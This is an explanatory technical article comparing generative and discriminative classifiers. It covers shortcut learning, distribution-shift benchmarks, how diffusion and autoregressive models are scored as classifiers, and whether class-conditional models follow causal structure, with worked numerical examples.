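# Generative versus discriminative training as a route to causally structured models

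## What separates a generative classifier from a discriminative one?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a product review, to one of a fixed set of labels. Engineers train it by giving it many inputs with their correct labels and adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit these examples. A discriminative classifier learns only how to map inputs to labels. A generative classifier learns what inputs look like under each label, then labels a new input by comparing how well the input fits what it learned about each label.

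Both approaches predate deep learning. The generative one goes back at least to Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936 (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*). Generative classifiers later fell out of favour, largely because there were no good models of images and sentences. Two kinds of modern model now fill that gap and can serve as classifiers: diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and autoregressive models, which predict text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Researchers have begun to test whether these classifiers make different mistakes from the discriminative networks that dominate the field.

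### Bayes' rule and the two training objectives

Write x for the input and y for the label. A discriminative classifier outputs p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. A generative classifier rests on p(x|y), the class-conditional likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to input x when told that the label is y. (For continuous data such as pixel values it is a density.) To get from likelihoods to a label the classifier needs one more quantity, the prior p(y), which is how common each label is before anyone looks at the input. Bayes' rule joins them:

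p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all labels. It is the same for every label, so the classifier can leave it out and pick the label with the largest p(x|y) p(y).

Suppose a photo collection is 80% cows and 20% camels, and we record only whether each animal shows a hump and whether it stands on grass or sand. A few of the camels show no hump because they face the camera. A new photo shows an animal with no hump, standing on sand. If the two features are independent given the label, we can multiply their probabilities under each label.

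| | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of no hump under this label | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Probability of sand under this label | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Class-conditional likelihood of the photo | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Likelihood times prior | 0.0392 | 0.0180 |
| Probability of the label given the photo | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The photo is more likely under "camel" than under "cow", but the classifier labels it "cow" because cows are four times as common. With equal priors, it would have labeled the photo "camel", with probability 0.65. The prior can therefore determine the label, and researchers handle it in different ways. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned text-to-image generators into classifiers and assumed that all labels were equally common.

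Training differs too. Given n labelled examples, the usual discriminative objective is to maximise the sum of log p(yᵢ|xᵢ), and the generative objective is to maximise the sum of log p(xᵢ|yᵢ), with the prior coming from a count of the labels. Adding the log prior to the generative objective gives the log of the joint probability p(x,y), which splits in two ways:

log p(x,y) = log p(y) + log p(x|y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

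The generative objective, log p(x, y), equals the discriminative objective, log p(y | x), plus an extra term, log p(x). *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) likens this to training on two tasks at once. Because of the extra term, a generative model can improve its score by better describing any part of the input, including parts that have no bearing on the label. Describing those parts does not improve a discriminative model's score.

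If a generative classifier's p(x|y) and p(y) were exactly right, Bayes' rule would give the same p(y|x) that a perfect discriminative classifier outputs. Any difference between the two classifiers must therefore come from how imperfect models behave after training on finite data.

For a long time, most people expected that difference to favour discriminative classifiers. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, cite the learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly, without first solving the more general problem of modelling p(x|y). They also set out the cleanest way to compare the approaches, which is to fit one family of probability models twice, once to the joint likelihood and once to the labels alone. They call the two resulting classifiers a generative-discriminative pair.

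The best-known pair is linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression, which Bradley Efron compared in 1975. Linear discriminant analysis models the inputs under each label with a Gaussian (a bell curve), with a separate mean for each label and the same spread for all. Suppose a single measurement x has mean 0 under label A, mean 2 under label B, and variance 1 under both, and the labels are equally common. The log of the ratio of B's likelihood to A's is 2x − 2, so the classifier picks B when x is above 1, and the probability of B is 1/(1 + exp(−(2x − 2))). Logistic regression uses the same S-shaped formula, but replaces 2 and −2 with free parameters β and θ and fits them to make the training labels probable, without estimating a mean or a variance. Naive Bayes is also paired with logistic regression, as the generative classifier. It treats the features as independent once the label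 is fixed, as in the cow-and-camel table. For yes-or-no features, it learns by counting how often each occurs under each label.

Large generative and discriminative neural networks rarely differ only in their training objective. An image generator and an image classifier usually also differ in architecture, size and training data, which makes it harder to attribute any contrast between them to the objective.

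### Shortcuts

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the standard illustration of what can go wrong. It shows a commercial image tagger's output for three photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For two photographs of cows by the sea, the top five labels did not include "cow". One list included "mammal", but the other had only labels like "water", "beach" and "outdoors".

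Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, interpret the example as a model using grass to predict "cow". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Three photographs are thin evidence, but the paper also includes a toy example that shows the mechanism clearly. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with this arrangement, but when the shapes moved to other corners, it did no better than guessing because it had learned their positions. The ordinary test images had the same arrangement as the training images, so a good score on them did not reveal the problem.

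A core feature is one whose relation to the label holds in every environment of interest, like the body of a cow. A spurious attribute, like the grass, is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere. Which features count as core depends on where people intend to use the model. If it will only sort pictures from one alpine farm, grass might work fine.

Geirhos and colleagues partly blame discriminative learning itself. A discriminative model can rely on any feature that separates the labels in its training set, and its objective doesn't require it to represent what a realistic example looks like. A generative classifier can also follow a spurious feature, as the cow-and-camel table shows. Its class-conditional likelihood includes the figures for both sand and humps. Sand favours "camel" by 18 to 1, while the missing hump favours "cow" by just under 10 to 1, so with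 equal priors the classifier calls the cow on the beach a camel. Although it has modelled the core feature, its answer depends on how much weight each feature gets, and here the spurious one gets more.

### Kinds of shift and ways to score them

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trains on and the data it later runs on. In-distribution accuracy is the share of new examples from the training source that the model gets right, such as new photographs of cows on the same pastures. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share it gets right from a shifted source, such as photographs of cows on beaches.

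*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, treats all data as a mixture of domains, each with its own fixed distribution. A shift is a change in the mixture weights. Under subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the proportions change. For example, in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces used to predict hair colour, only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men, but a test may give that group as much weight as any other.

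Under domain shift, the inputs come from a source that was absent from training. For example, a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from three hospitals may be tested on slides from a fourth. Koh and colleagues use the term "domain generalization" for the task of handling this shift. They note that the two kinds of shift can be hard to separate, since a domain may be present in training but very rare. Their satellite-image dataset combines both, because the test images come from later years than the training images and models must do well in every region.

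Beery and colleagues measured the effect of a domain shift by training a network on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest, then testing it at those locations and at nine new ones. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones, though the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. The scenery around the animal therefore accounts for some of the errors, but probably not for all of the gap between familiar and new locations.

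Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut, because failing on every example in a group that makes up about 1% of the data lowers the average by only about one percentage point. Many studies therefore report worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) divide a dataset into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute, and score the model on the group where it does worst. They made their Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, so that the background usually matches the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard discriminative network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

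A high score under shift may also mean only that a model is good at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two possibilities with a measure they call effective robustness. Across ordinary models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy on a shifted test closely. Effective robustness is what remains after subtracting that prediction:

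ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the trend across ordinary models. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 under shift and another whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is still more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. If the trend predicted shifted accuracies of 0.64 for the first model and 0.76 for the second (both invented figures), the first would have an effective robustness of 0.11 and the second would have zero.

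The measure is not enough on its own, because a change that lowers both accuracies can still raise it. It is also hard to improve. Among the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested, the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied data, and even that did not always work. Some generative classifiers are built from image generators with enormous training sets, so if one of them lands above the trend, its training data may be the reason.

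### The claim in three parts

The case for generative classifiers often arrives as a single thought, but it contains three claims that need different evidence. Each concerns a model that has to account for the whole input:

- (a) it relies less on shortcuts;
- (b) it is more accurate under distribution shift;
- (c) it has these advantages because it follows the causal direction, from the object to the image.

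Li and colleagues argue for the first two. They hypothesise that a discriminative model can fit most of its training examples with the spurious attribute and then has little left to learn from, whereas a generative model must also capture the core features because they are part of the input. They add that generative training may favour features that consistently agree with the label, but they don't describe either idea in terms of causes.

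The causal claim comes from a different line of work. If a cow causes the pixels in its photograph, then predicting "cow" from the pixels runs from effect to cause, which researchers call anticausal learning. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) argues that generalising far beyond the training data is often difficult in that direction, and that causal models should do the validation and extrapolation. The idea that vision infers the causes of an image is much older, and Jaini and colleagues trace it to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1867. In *Vision as Bayesian inference*, Yuille and Kersten (2006) describe a version called analysis by synthesis, in which quick cues suggest what is in the picture and a generative model checks each suggestion against the image, though they stress that Bayesian inference does not always require the synthesis step.

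Claims (a) and (b) could both be true while (c) is false. Under Bayes' rule, we can factor p(x,y) through p(x|y) whichever variable causes the other. When a moderator reads a comment and then marks it as toxic, for example, the text causes the label. A model of p(text|label) then runs against the causal direction, but its training objective still covers every word. If such a model resisted shortcuts as well as an image model does, the requirement to describe the whole input would explain that resistance better than causal direction would.

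Either of claims (a) and (b) can also be true without the other. A classifier might ignore backgrounds but recognize shapes so badly that its accuracy under shift is poor. Another might rely on the background as much as other classifiers do, yet be more accurate under shift because it is better overall. And when a generative classifier does better on both counts, the objective is only one possible cause. Jaini and colleagues caution that the models in their comparison differ in training data, architecture and training procedure, so no single factor can explain the differences between them.

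## How does an image or text generator become a classifier?

Classifying by Bayes' rule requires a value for p(x|y). An autoregressive model provides it directly, because it assigns a probability to every token of its input. A diffusion model does not, so classifying with one requires a substitute. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) use nearly the same substitute, which measures how well the model removes noise from an image when given a label. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets no training on labelled examples from the task.

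### Scoring labels by denoising

A diffusion model learns from images that its developers have deliberately spoiled. They take an image x, pick a timestep t between 1 and 1,000, and mix the image with random Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so x₁ is almost clean and x₁₀₀₀ is almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ, the timestep and a label or caption y, and estimates the noise. Call its estimate ε̂(xₜ, y). To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in small steps. To classify a picture, one does this instead:

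1. Draw a timestep t and some noise ε, and make xₜ from the test image.
2. Run the network on xₜ once for each label. If the model takes text, word the label as a caption, such as "a photo of a Samoyed".
3. Record the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, y)‖² for each label.
4. Repeat with fresh t and ε, average the errors for each label, and pick the label with the lowest average.

The link to likelihood comes from the theory of diffusion models. The exact p(x|y) is an integral over every sequence of noisy images that could have led to x, which is intractable. What one can estimate is a variational lower bound, a quantity that log p(x|y) never falls below. Apart from a small term for the last denoising step, which Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues drop, it is:

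log p(x|y) ≥ C − E[ Σₜ wₜ ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, y)‖² ]

Here E is the average over noise draws, wₜ is the weight on timestep t, and C is the same for every label. Because of the minus sign, a lower error means a higher likelihood. (The formula in the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues lacks the minus sign, though their text describes this relationship correctly.) Setting every weight to 1 and averaging over timesteps gives the score in step 4.

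This method makes two approximations. First, it ranks labels by a lower bound on the likelihood, which is reliable only if the gap between the bound and the true likelihood is about the same for each label. Second, it uses equal weights, which replaces the bound with the usual training loss for these models. That loss tends to classify better than the bound.

The method also needs a model whose denoising depends on the label. Imagen, Google's text-to-image system, first generates a 64 × 64 image, then enlarges it with two further diffusion models. Clark and Jaini found that only the first model was a good classifier, and one of the enlarging models reached only 16.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The enlarging models receive the small image as well as the caption, so they denoise well whatever the caption is.

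### Sharing noise and dropping labels

The error depends far more on the noise draw than on the label. In an invented example, a photo of a Great Pyrenees gets errors of 0.50 under "Samoyed" and 0.49 under "Great Pyrenees" on one draw, and 0.62 and 0.61 on another. The right label has the lower error on both draws. But if we had scored "Samoyed" on the first draw and "Great Pyrenees" on the second, we would have compared 0.50 with 0.61 and chosen the wrong label.

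Both groups therefore use the same timesteps and noise for every label, as in a paired statistical test. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues report that with separate draws, even thousands of samples were not enough to distinguish the classes reliably. In Clark and Jaini's test with Imagen on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, sharing the noise cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about 100.

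Dropping unlikely labels early cut their computation by another factor of 8 to 10. They score each label at least 20 times, then discard any that a paired t-test finds clearly worse than the current leader. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues instead drop labels in fixed stages. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, they score each breed 25 times, keep the best five, and score each of those another 225 times.

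A discriminative model can also narrow the choice of labels before the generative model classifies the image. When CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, supplied a shortlist of 20 labels, the time per ImageNet image fell from 1,000 seconds to 150, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 62.6%. This hybrid no longer tests generative classification alone, and Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues left it out of their other results.

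The averaged errors are less useful for measuring confidence. Exponentiating and normalising them gives probabilities, but Clark and Jaini found these probabilities poorly calibrated because the error estimates are so noisy. For Imagen, the number of model runs needed to eliminate the other labels better predicted how often the answer was right.

### Weighting the timesteps

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues weight the error in the predicted noise equally at all timesteps. Clark and Jaini weight the error between the original image and the network's guess at that image, using wₜ = exp(−7t), with t rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The image error equals the noise error times (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ, which is close to zero when there is little noise and very large when there is a lot. So although exp(−7t) is largest for nearly clean images, it gives them less weight than equal weighting does when both schemes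 are converted to the same error.

They arrived at the formula by fitting weights to labelled CIFAR-100 images and choosing a simple curve of similar shape. They then compared several schemes on Caltech101, a set of object photographs that had played no part in that choice. (For this comparison their appendix gives the curve as exp(−6t).)

| Weighting | Imagen accuracy | Stable Diffusion accuracy |
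|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on the noise error | 56.1% | 71.4% |
| Weights of the true lower bound | 62.0% | 71.9% |
| Exponential curve | 68.9% | 73.0% |
| Weights learned from labelled examples | 70.2% | 73.1% |

Imagen gains 13 points from the exponential curve, while Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, gains less than two. Other models work best with equal weights. In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) tested five weighting schemes on the same network, a diffusion model called DiT trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was 75.1% with equal weights, 66.3% with the weights of the true bound, and 12.6% with the worst scheme.

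Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues also sometimes replaced the squared error with the absolute error, though they had no theoretical reason to. This raised accuracy from 84.4% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 26.4% to 22.1% on aircraft types, so they picked whichever worked better for each dataset.

In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) examined how much the weights matter in harder tasks, where the model must choose between captions such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear" and "a parking meter right of a teddy bear". They tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. The newest, SD3-m, was the best at spatial position, ahead of CLIP. On the other kinds of task, CLIP usually won, and the older versions often beat SD3-m.

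SD3-m's accuracy depends heavily on how its errors are weighted. Fitting new weights, with 5% of each dataset for training and another 5% for validation, raised its accuracy from 63% to 98% on a task that requires matching colours to objects in computer-drawn scenes. On a task about the positions of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 30% to 42%. The older versions gained much less. So SD3-m's errors already contained the information needed for the colour task, but equal weighting had obscured it. However, weights fitted to labels are a small discriminative classifier on top of the generative one, so the 98% is not a purely generative result.

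No fixed formula had the same effect. Compared with equal weights, exp(−7t) improved SD3-m's performance on the colour task but worsened it on the other eight tasks in that comparison. However, Jeong and colleagues define their loss on the noise error, so their exp(−7t) may not be the same weighting as Clark and Jaini's.

They suspect that the problem is a domain gap, meaning that real photographs look different from the pictures SD3-m generates. To test this, they had each model classify its own images and those generated by the other versions. In a task where the caption names two objects, SD3-m scored 96% on its own images but 52% on those from SD1.5, the oldest version, using 30 timesteps per label. With 100 timesteps, its score on the SD1.5 images rose to 70%, so part of the gap came from too little sampling.

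Across seven real datasets, the gain from new weights was larger where the real images differed more from SD3-m's own, as measured by CLIP, but the older versions showed no such pattern. Teaching SD3-m the visual style of two datasets lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 57.1% on one and raised it from 26.5% to 29.3% on the other. Accuracy clearly drops on unfamiliar images, but a mismatch of style alone does not seem to explain the drop, and seven datasets are a small sample.

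### Scoring text token by token

Autoregressive models need no stand-in. Li and colleagues put a label token at the start of each training text, in place of the usual marker that opens a sequence, and train the model to predict each following token. The log-likelihood of a text is then a sum:

log p(x|y) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

To classify a text with a text generator, run the model once with each label token in front of the text and pick the label with the highest sum of token log-probabilities. Each label needs only one run because the whole text is already known, so the model can score all its tokens in parallel.

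Take a film review that consists of the four tokens "not a dull moment", and suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Token, given the label and the tokens before it | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| dull | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| moment | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.00018 | 0.00010 |
| Sum of natural logs | −8.62 | −9.21 |

"Not" on its own favours the negative label by 2.5 to 1. "Dull" cancels this, because after "not a" it is more common in praise, and the other two tokens together favour the positive label. With equal priors, the probability of "positive" is 0.00018/0.00028, or 0.64.

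### Choosing an order for images

An image has to become a sequence before an autoregressive model can score it. A separate network, the tokenizer, divides the image into patches and replaces each with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. The ImageNet models of Sudakov and colleagues represent a 256 × 256 image as 256 tokens from a codebook of 16,384 entries. The sum then works as it does for text, but it gives the likelihood of the tokens, not the pixels.

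Unlike text, an image has no inherent order, so models that predict an image piece by piece traditionally use raster order, left to right and top to bottom. Such a model can use everything above when it predicts the bottom rows, but it has little context for the top rows.

Visual autoregressive (VAR) models instead go from coarse to fine. The tokenizer produces a series of token maps r₁, r₂, …, r_K of increasing resolution, and the model predicts each whole map from the coarser ones:

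p(x|y) = Πₖ p(rₖ | r₁, …, rₖ₋₁, y)

In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) use the coarse maps to discard labels with little computation. The first five maps contain only 55 of the 680 tokens, but they cover the whole picture, which is often enough to tell a fish from a hen. The classifier scores all labels on the first six maps and keeps ten. It then scores those ten on all the maps and keeps three for a final comparison.

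Small changes to an image's features can change many of its tokens. When Chen and colleagues added slight noise to the features, 69% of the tokens changed, though the decoded picture looked almost the same. They therefore add up the likelihoods of several slightly noisy copies. With ten copies, accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 83.3% to 88.3%. Their full system is also fine-tuned to raise the likelihood of an image under its true label and to penalise a high likelihood under a wrong one. Its training is therefore partly discriminative.

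Sudakov and colleagues avoid committing to any order. They use RandAR, a model that learns to predict image tokens in random orders, with a position token before each image token to tell the model which patch comes next. For a given order π, the model gives a likelihood p(x|π, y). The likelihood without a fixed order is the average over all orders, and Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on its log:

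log p(x|y) = log E_π[p(x|π, y)] ≥ E_π[log p(x|π, y)] ≈ (1/K) Σₖ log p(x|πₖ, y)

In practice, the classifier averages each label's log-likelihood over K random token orders, using the same orders for every label. A smaller RandAR model reached 67.0% accuracy on ImageNet with one random order, below the 70.1% of a matching model trained in raster order. Its accuracy rose to 72.6% with two orders and 76.9% with twenty.

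Averaging the likelihoods before taking the log works less well. With twenty orders, their larger model scored 76.0% this way and 81.3% with the lower bound. Sudakov and colleagues suggest that the bound does better because the model was trained on it. It may also help that the bound weights every order equally. If two orders give log-likelihoods of −900 and −950, the average of the logs counts both equally, while the average of the likelihoods depends almost entirely on the first.

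### The cost of one likelihood per label

A discriminative network scores all its labels in one run. A generative classifier must score the input separately under each label, so the computation grows with the number of labels unless it can rule some out early. A diffusion model typically needs 100 to 250 network evaluations to estimate the score for each label. Even when ruling out labels early, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed 18 seconds to classify one pet photograph with Stable Diffusion and about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet image, which has 1,000 possible labels.

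Autoregressive scoring needs much less computation than diffusion scoring. On the 100-class subset, Chen and colleagues' system used 89 times less than a pruned diffusion classifier, with 89.3% accuracy against 90.3%. It still needed about 1,100 times as much as ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network that scored 91.9%. Sudakov and colleagues measured running time on a single graphics processor and found that their random-order classifier was more accurate than one using DiT and up to 25 times faster. Both teams also tried MeanFlow, a diffusion model that generates pictures in very few steps, but it classified much worse than DiT for a similar amount of computation.

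The heavy computation also limits the evidence, because researchers test on fewer images to reduce it. Clark and Jaini used 4,096 images per dataset, Sudakov and colleagues used 2,000 for several of their datasets, and Chen and colleagues used ten per class to measure accuracy under distribution shift. With 2,000 images and an accuracy near 77%, the 95% margin of error is almost two percentage points either way, which is larger than some of the differences between classifiers in these papers.

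## In what sense would a class-conditional model be causal?

Claim (c), that generative classifiers owe their advantages to following the causal direction, depends on an asymmetry between causes and effects. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) describes this asymmetry for two variables, a cause C and an effect E. The effect is given by E = φ(C, N), where φ is a fixed function and N is noise independent of C. Together, φ and the noise determine p(E|C), the mechanism that turns causes into effects.

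They assume that this mechanism is independent of p(C), the distribution of the cause, meaning that neither contains information about the other. A change in one therefore gives no reason to expect a change in the other. For example, the basic machinery of gene splicing may work the same way in many species even though their genomes differ. In the reverse direction, p(E) and p(C|E) are usually not independent, because both depend on the mechanism and on p(C) and so tend to change together.

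### Predicting effects and predicting causes

In causal prediction, the input x is the cause and the label y is the effect. If the distribution of inputs changes, p(y|x) should stay the same, because it is the mechanism. In anticausal prediction, the label is the cause and the input is its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 causes hand movements that leave an image of a 7. Here the mechanism is p(x|y), while p(y|x) also depends on how common each digit is. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling p(x|y) first and getting p(y|x) from Bayes' rule, which is what a generative classifier does.

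In a version of their numerical example, y is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, and x is y plus noise between −1 and 1. The average x for a given y is y, and this would still be true if y ranged from 0 to 20, but the best guess of y from x would change. If x is 10.5 and y cannot exceed 10, then y lies between 9.5 and 10, and the best guess is 9.75. If y can go up to 20, the best guess is 10.5.

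The independence assumption also leads to a prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on some labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. The unlabelled inputs give information only about p(x). In a causal problem, p(x) contains no information about p(y|x), so the extra inputs should not help. They may help in an anticausal problem. For example, if two kinds of animal produce two separate clusters of images, unlabelled images can show where the gap between the clusters lies.

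Schölkopf and colleagues ran no new experiments. They sorted the datasets from three earlier studies by causal direction and compared the published results.

| Earlier results | Inputs cause the label | Label causes some inputs, or a hidden variable causes both |
|---|---|---|
| 11 semi-supervised methods on 8 benchmark datasets | No significant gain on the only dataset | Gains on most datasets |
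| Self-training (the model labels extra data for itself) on 26 datasets | No significant gain on the 3 datasets | Gains on several datasets |
| Regression on 31 datasets | Usually little gain on the 9 datasets (p = 0.65) | Lower error on all 7 datasets (p = 0.016) |

The results fit the prediction, but the evidence is modest. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the datasets by their own judgement, left some out as unclear, and had only four causal datasets for classification. They also grouped anticausal datasets with confounded ones, in which a hidden variable causes both the input and the label. The survey therefore cannot show whether unlabelled data helps only when labels cause inputs.

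### Checking guesses with a causal model

In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf argue that a model of a causal mechanism might work on inputs far from the training data, because natural laws are continuous and apply to every input. A model that maps effects directly back to causes is less likely to work there, because even a simple function can have a complicated inverse. Multiplying two primes is easy, for example, but no one knows an efficient way to recover large primes from their product. The function x + sin x has an inverse, but no elementary formula expresses it.

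Their remedy is to guess a cause and check it. With an exact, deterministic model of how causes produce effects and a finite set of possible causes, one can try each cause until the model reproduces the observation, or conclude that none fits. To recognise a cat in a photograph, for example, one could run a photorealistic 3D renderer over a library of objects from every angle until an output matches. Adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes meant to fool a network, should not work against this procedure, because no rendering of a teapot looks like a slightly altered cat unless the renderer has flaws. An ordinary discriminative network can still help by suggesting which causes to try first.

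This guarantee assumes that the causal model is already known, and learning one may be hard. The paper supports its argument with earlier work in which researchers had such a model or could learn one. For example, physicists estimated the masses and spins of merging black holes by simulating gravitational waves for hundreds of thousands of settings and comparing them with the recorded signal.

A generative classifier also tries out candidates, but its candidates are labels. A renderer needs the object, the viewing angle and the rest of the scene, whereas a class-conditional model gets only the label "cat" and has to average over everything else, such as background and pose, according to how common each variation was in training. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf themselves say that a digit label is not the real input to the mechanism, because it summarises many different brain states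 that could lead someone to write that digit.

### Does a label cause an image?

Researchers disagree about whether labels cause images. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes three opinions about digit recognition: that the label causes the image, that the image causes the label, and that hidden variables cause both.

If the label stands for what the writer intended, it causes the image. But in many image datasets, people label finished images by naming what they see, so the image causes the label. Changing the image could change the annotator's label, but changing the label would not change the image.

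For such a dataset, the stable mechanism is p(y|x), since a careful annotator recognises a cow on a beach as easily as on grass. A discriminative classifier then already follows the causal direction, so its failure on beaches needs another explanation. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that even when p(y|x) stays the same, learning from limited data may favour simple functions that fit well where training inputs are common and badly elsewhere.

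Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, argue that neither the image nor the label causes the other. They imagine a photographer who takes a picture of a scene and labels it. Distracting the photographer could make the label wrong without changing the image, and breaking part of the camera's sensor would change the image but not the label. They conclude that hidden factors in the scene, such as the object's shape, cause both. Lu and colleagues make a similar proposal and call it the Agnostic Hypothesis.

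The broken-camera argument works only because the photographer saw the scene. An annotator who saw only the damaged picture might give it a different label. The causal direction therefore depends on how people made the dataset, and can be mixed. For example, pneumonia changes the lungs, which changes the X-ray, but if the recorded label is a radiologist's reading of that X-ray, the image causes the label.

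If hidden factors cause both the image and the label, then neither p(x|y) nor p(y|x) is a mechanism. Liu and colleagues divide the hidden factors into s, which affects both the image and the label, and v, which affects only the image. Shape would belong to s and background to v. The mechanisms are p(x|s,v) and p(y|s). Only p(s,v), which describes how often each shape appears with each background, changes between sources.

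### The correlation inside p(x|y)

Suppose the label does cause the image. The image still depends on other things, including the spurious attribute z, such as the background. Averaging over the possible backgrounds gives:

p(x|y) = Σ_z p(x|y,z) p(z|y)

The first factor, p(x|y,z), describes what a cow on sand looks like, which should be much the same in any collection. The second, p(z|y), describes how often cows stand on sand, the correlation that shifts between collections. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) attributes this correlation to selection bias in the collection of photos, so a model that learns p(x|y) perfectly also learns the bias.

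A causal factorization writes a joint distribution as a product of each variable's distribution given its direct causes. Here the label y and the background z both cause the image x, and selection links y and z, so we can model them jointly and write p(y,z) p(x|y,z). The product p(y) p(x|y) also equals p(x,y), but p(x|y) mixes the mechanism p(x|y,z) with the correlation between y and z. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) gives a more limited invariance for anticausal problems: given the label, only the part of the input that z does not affect keeps the same distribution.

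In a version of the cow and camel example with new numbers, cows and camels are equally common, and shape and background are independent given the label. A photo shows a cow-like shape on sand.

| | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this shape under the label | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Probability of sand under the label, in the training photos | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| **Probability of the label, with the training correlation** | **36%** | **64%** |
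| Probability of sand if background is independent of label | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **Probability of the label, without the correlation** | **83%** | **17%** |

The shape favours "cow" by 5 to 1 and the sand favours "camel" by 9 to 1, so an exact generative classifier gives "cow" a probability of 5/(5 + 9), or 36%. (The photo shows sand, so the other terms in the sum over z are zero.) If we keep p(x|y,z) but make z independent of y, the sand no longer favours either animal, and the probability rises to 5/(5 + 1), or 83%.

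The 36% is correct for new photos from the training source, and an exact discriminative classifier would also give it. More data or a better image model would only bring the estimate closer to 36%. To get 83%, the classifier needs to treat the sand as background whose link to the label may not last, and p(x|y) alone does not contain that information.

The right answer depends on the collection. Where sand favoured cows by 9 to 1, it would be 45/46, or 98%, rather than 83%. Ignoring the correlation is a cautious choice when the correlation in new data is unknown. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this. The best classifier for a balanced distribution, in which all labels are equally common and z is independent of y, has the lowest worst-case loss across environments. This holds if p(x|y,z) stays fixed, the image separates y from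 z cleanly enough, and the environments vary so widely that a classifier fitted to any one correlation does worse than guessing in some other environment.

Making z independent of y is not always enough. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* that some features depend on both, such as how strongly an animal stands out from the ground. Such a feature can help predict the label even when the background alone does not, and its relation to the label changes when the correlation between label and background changes.

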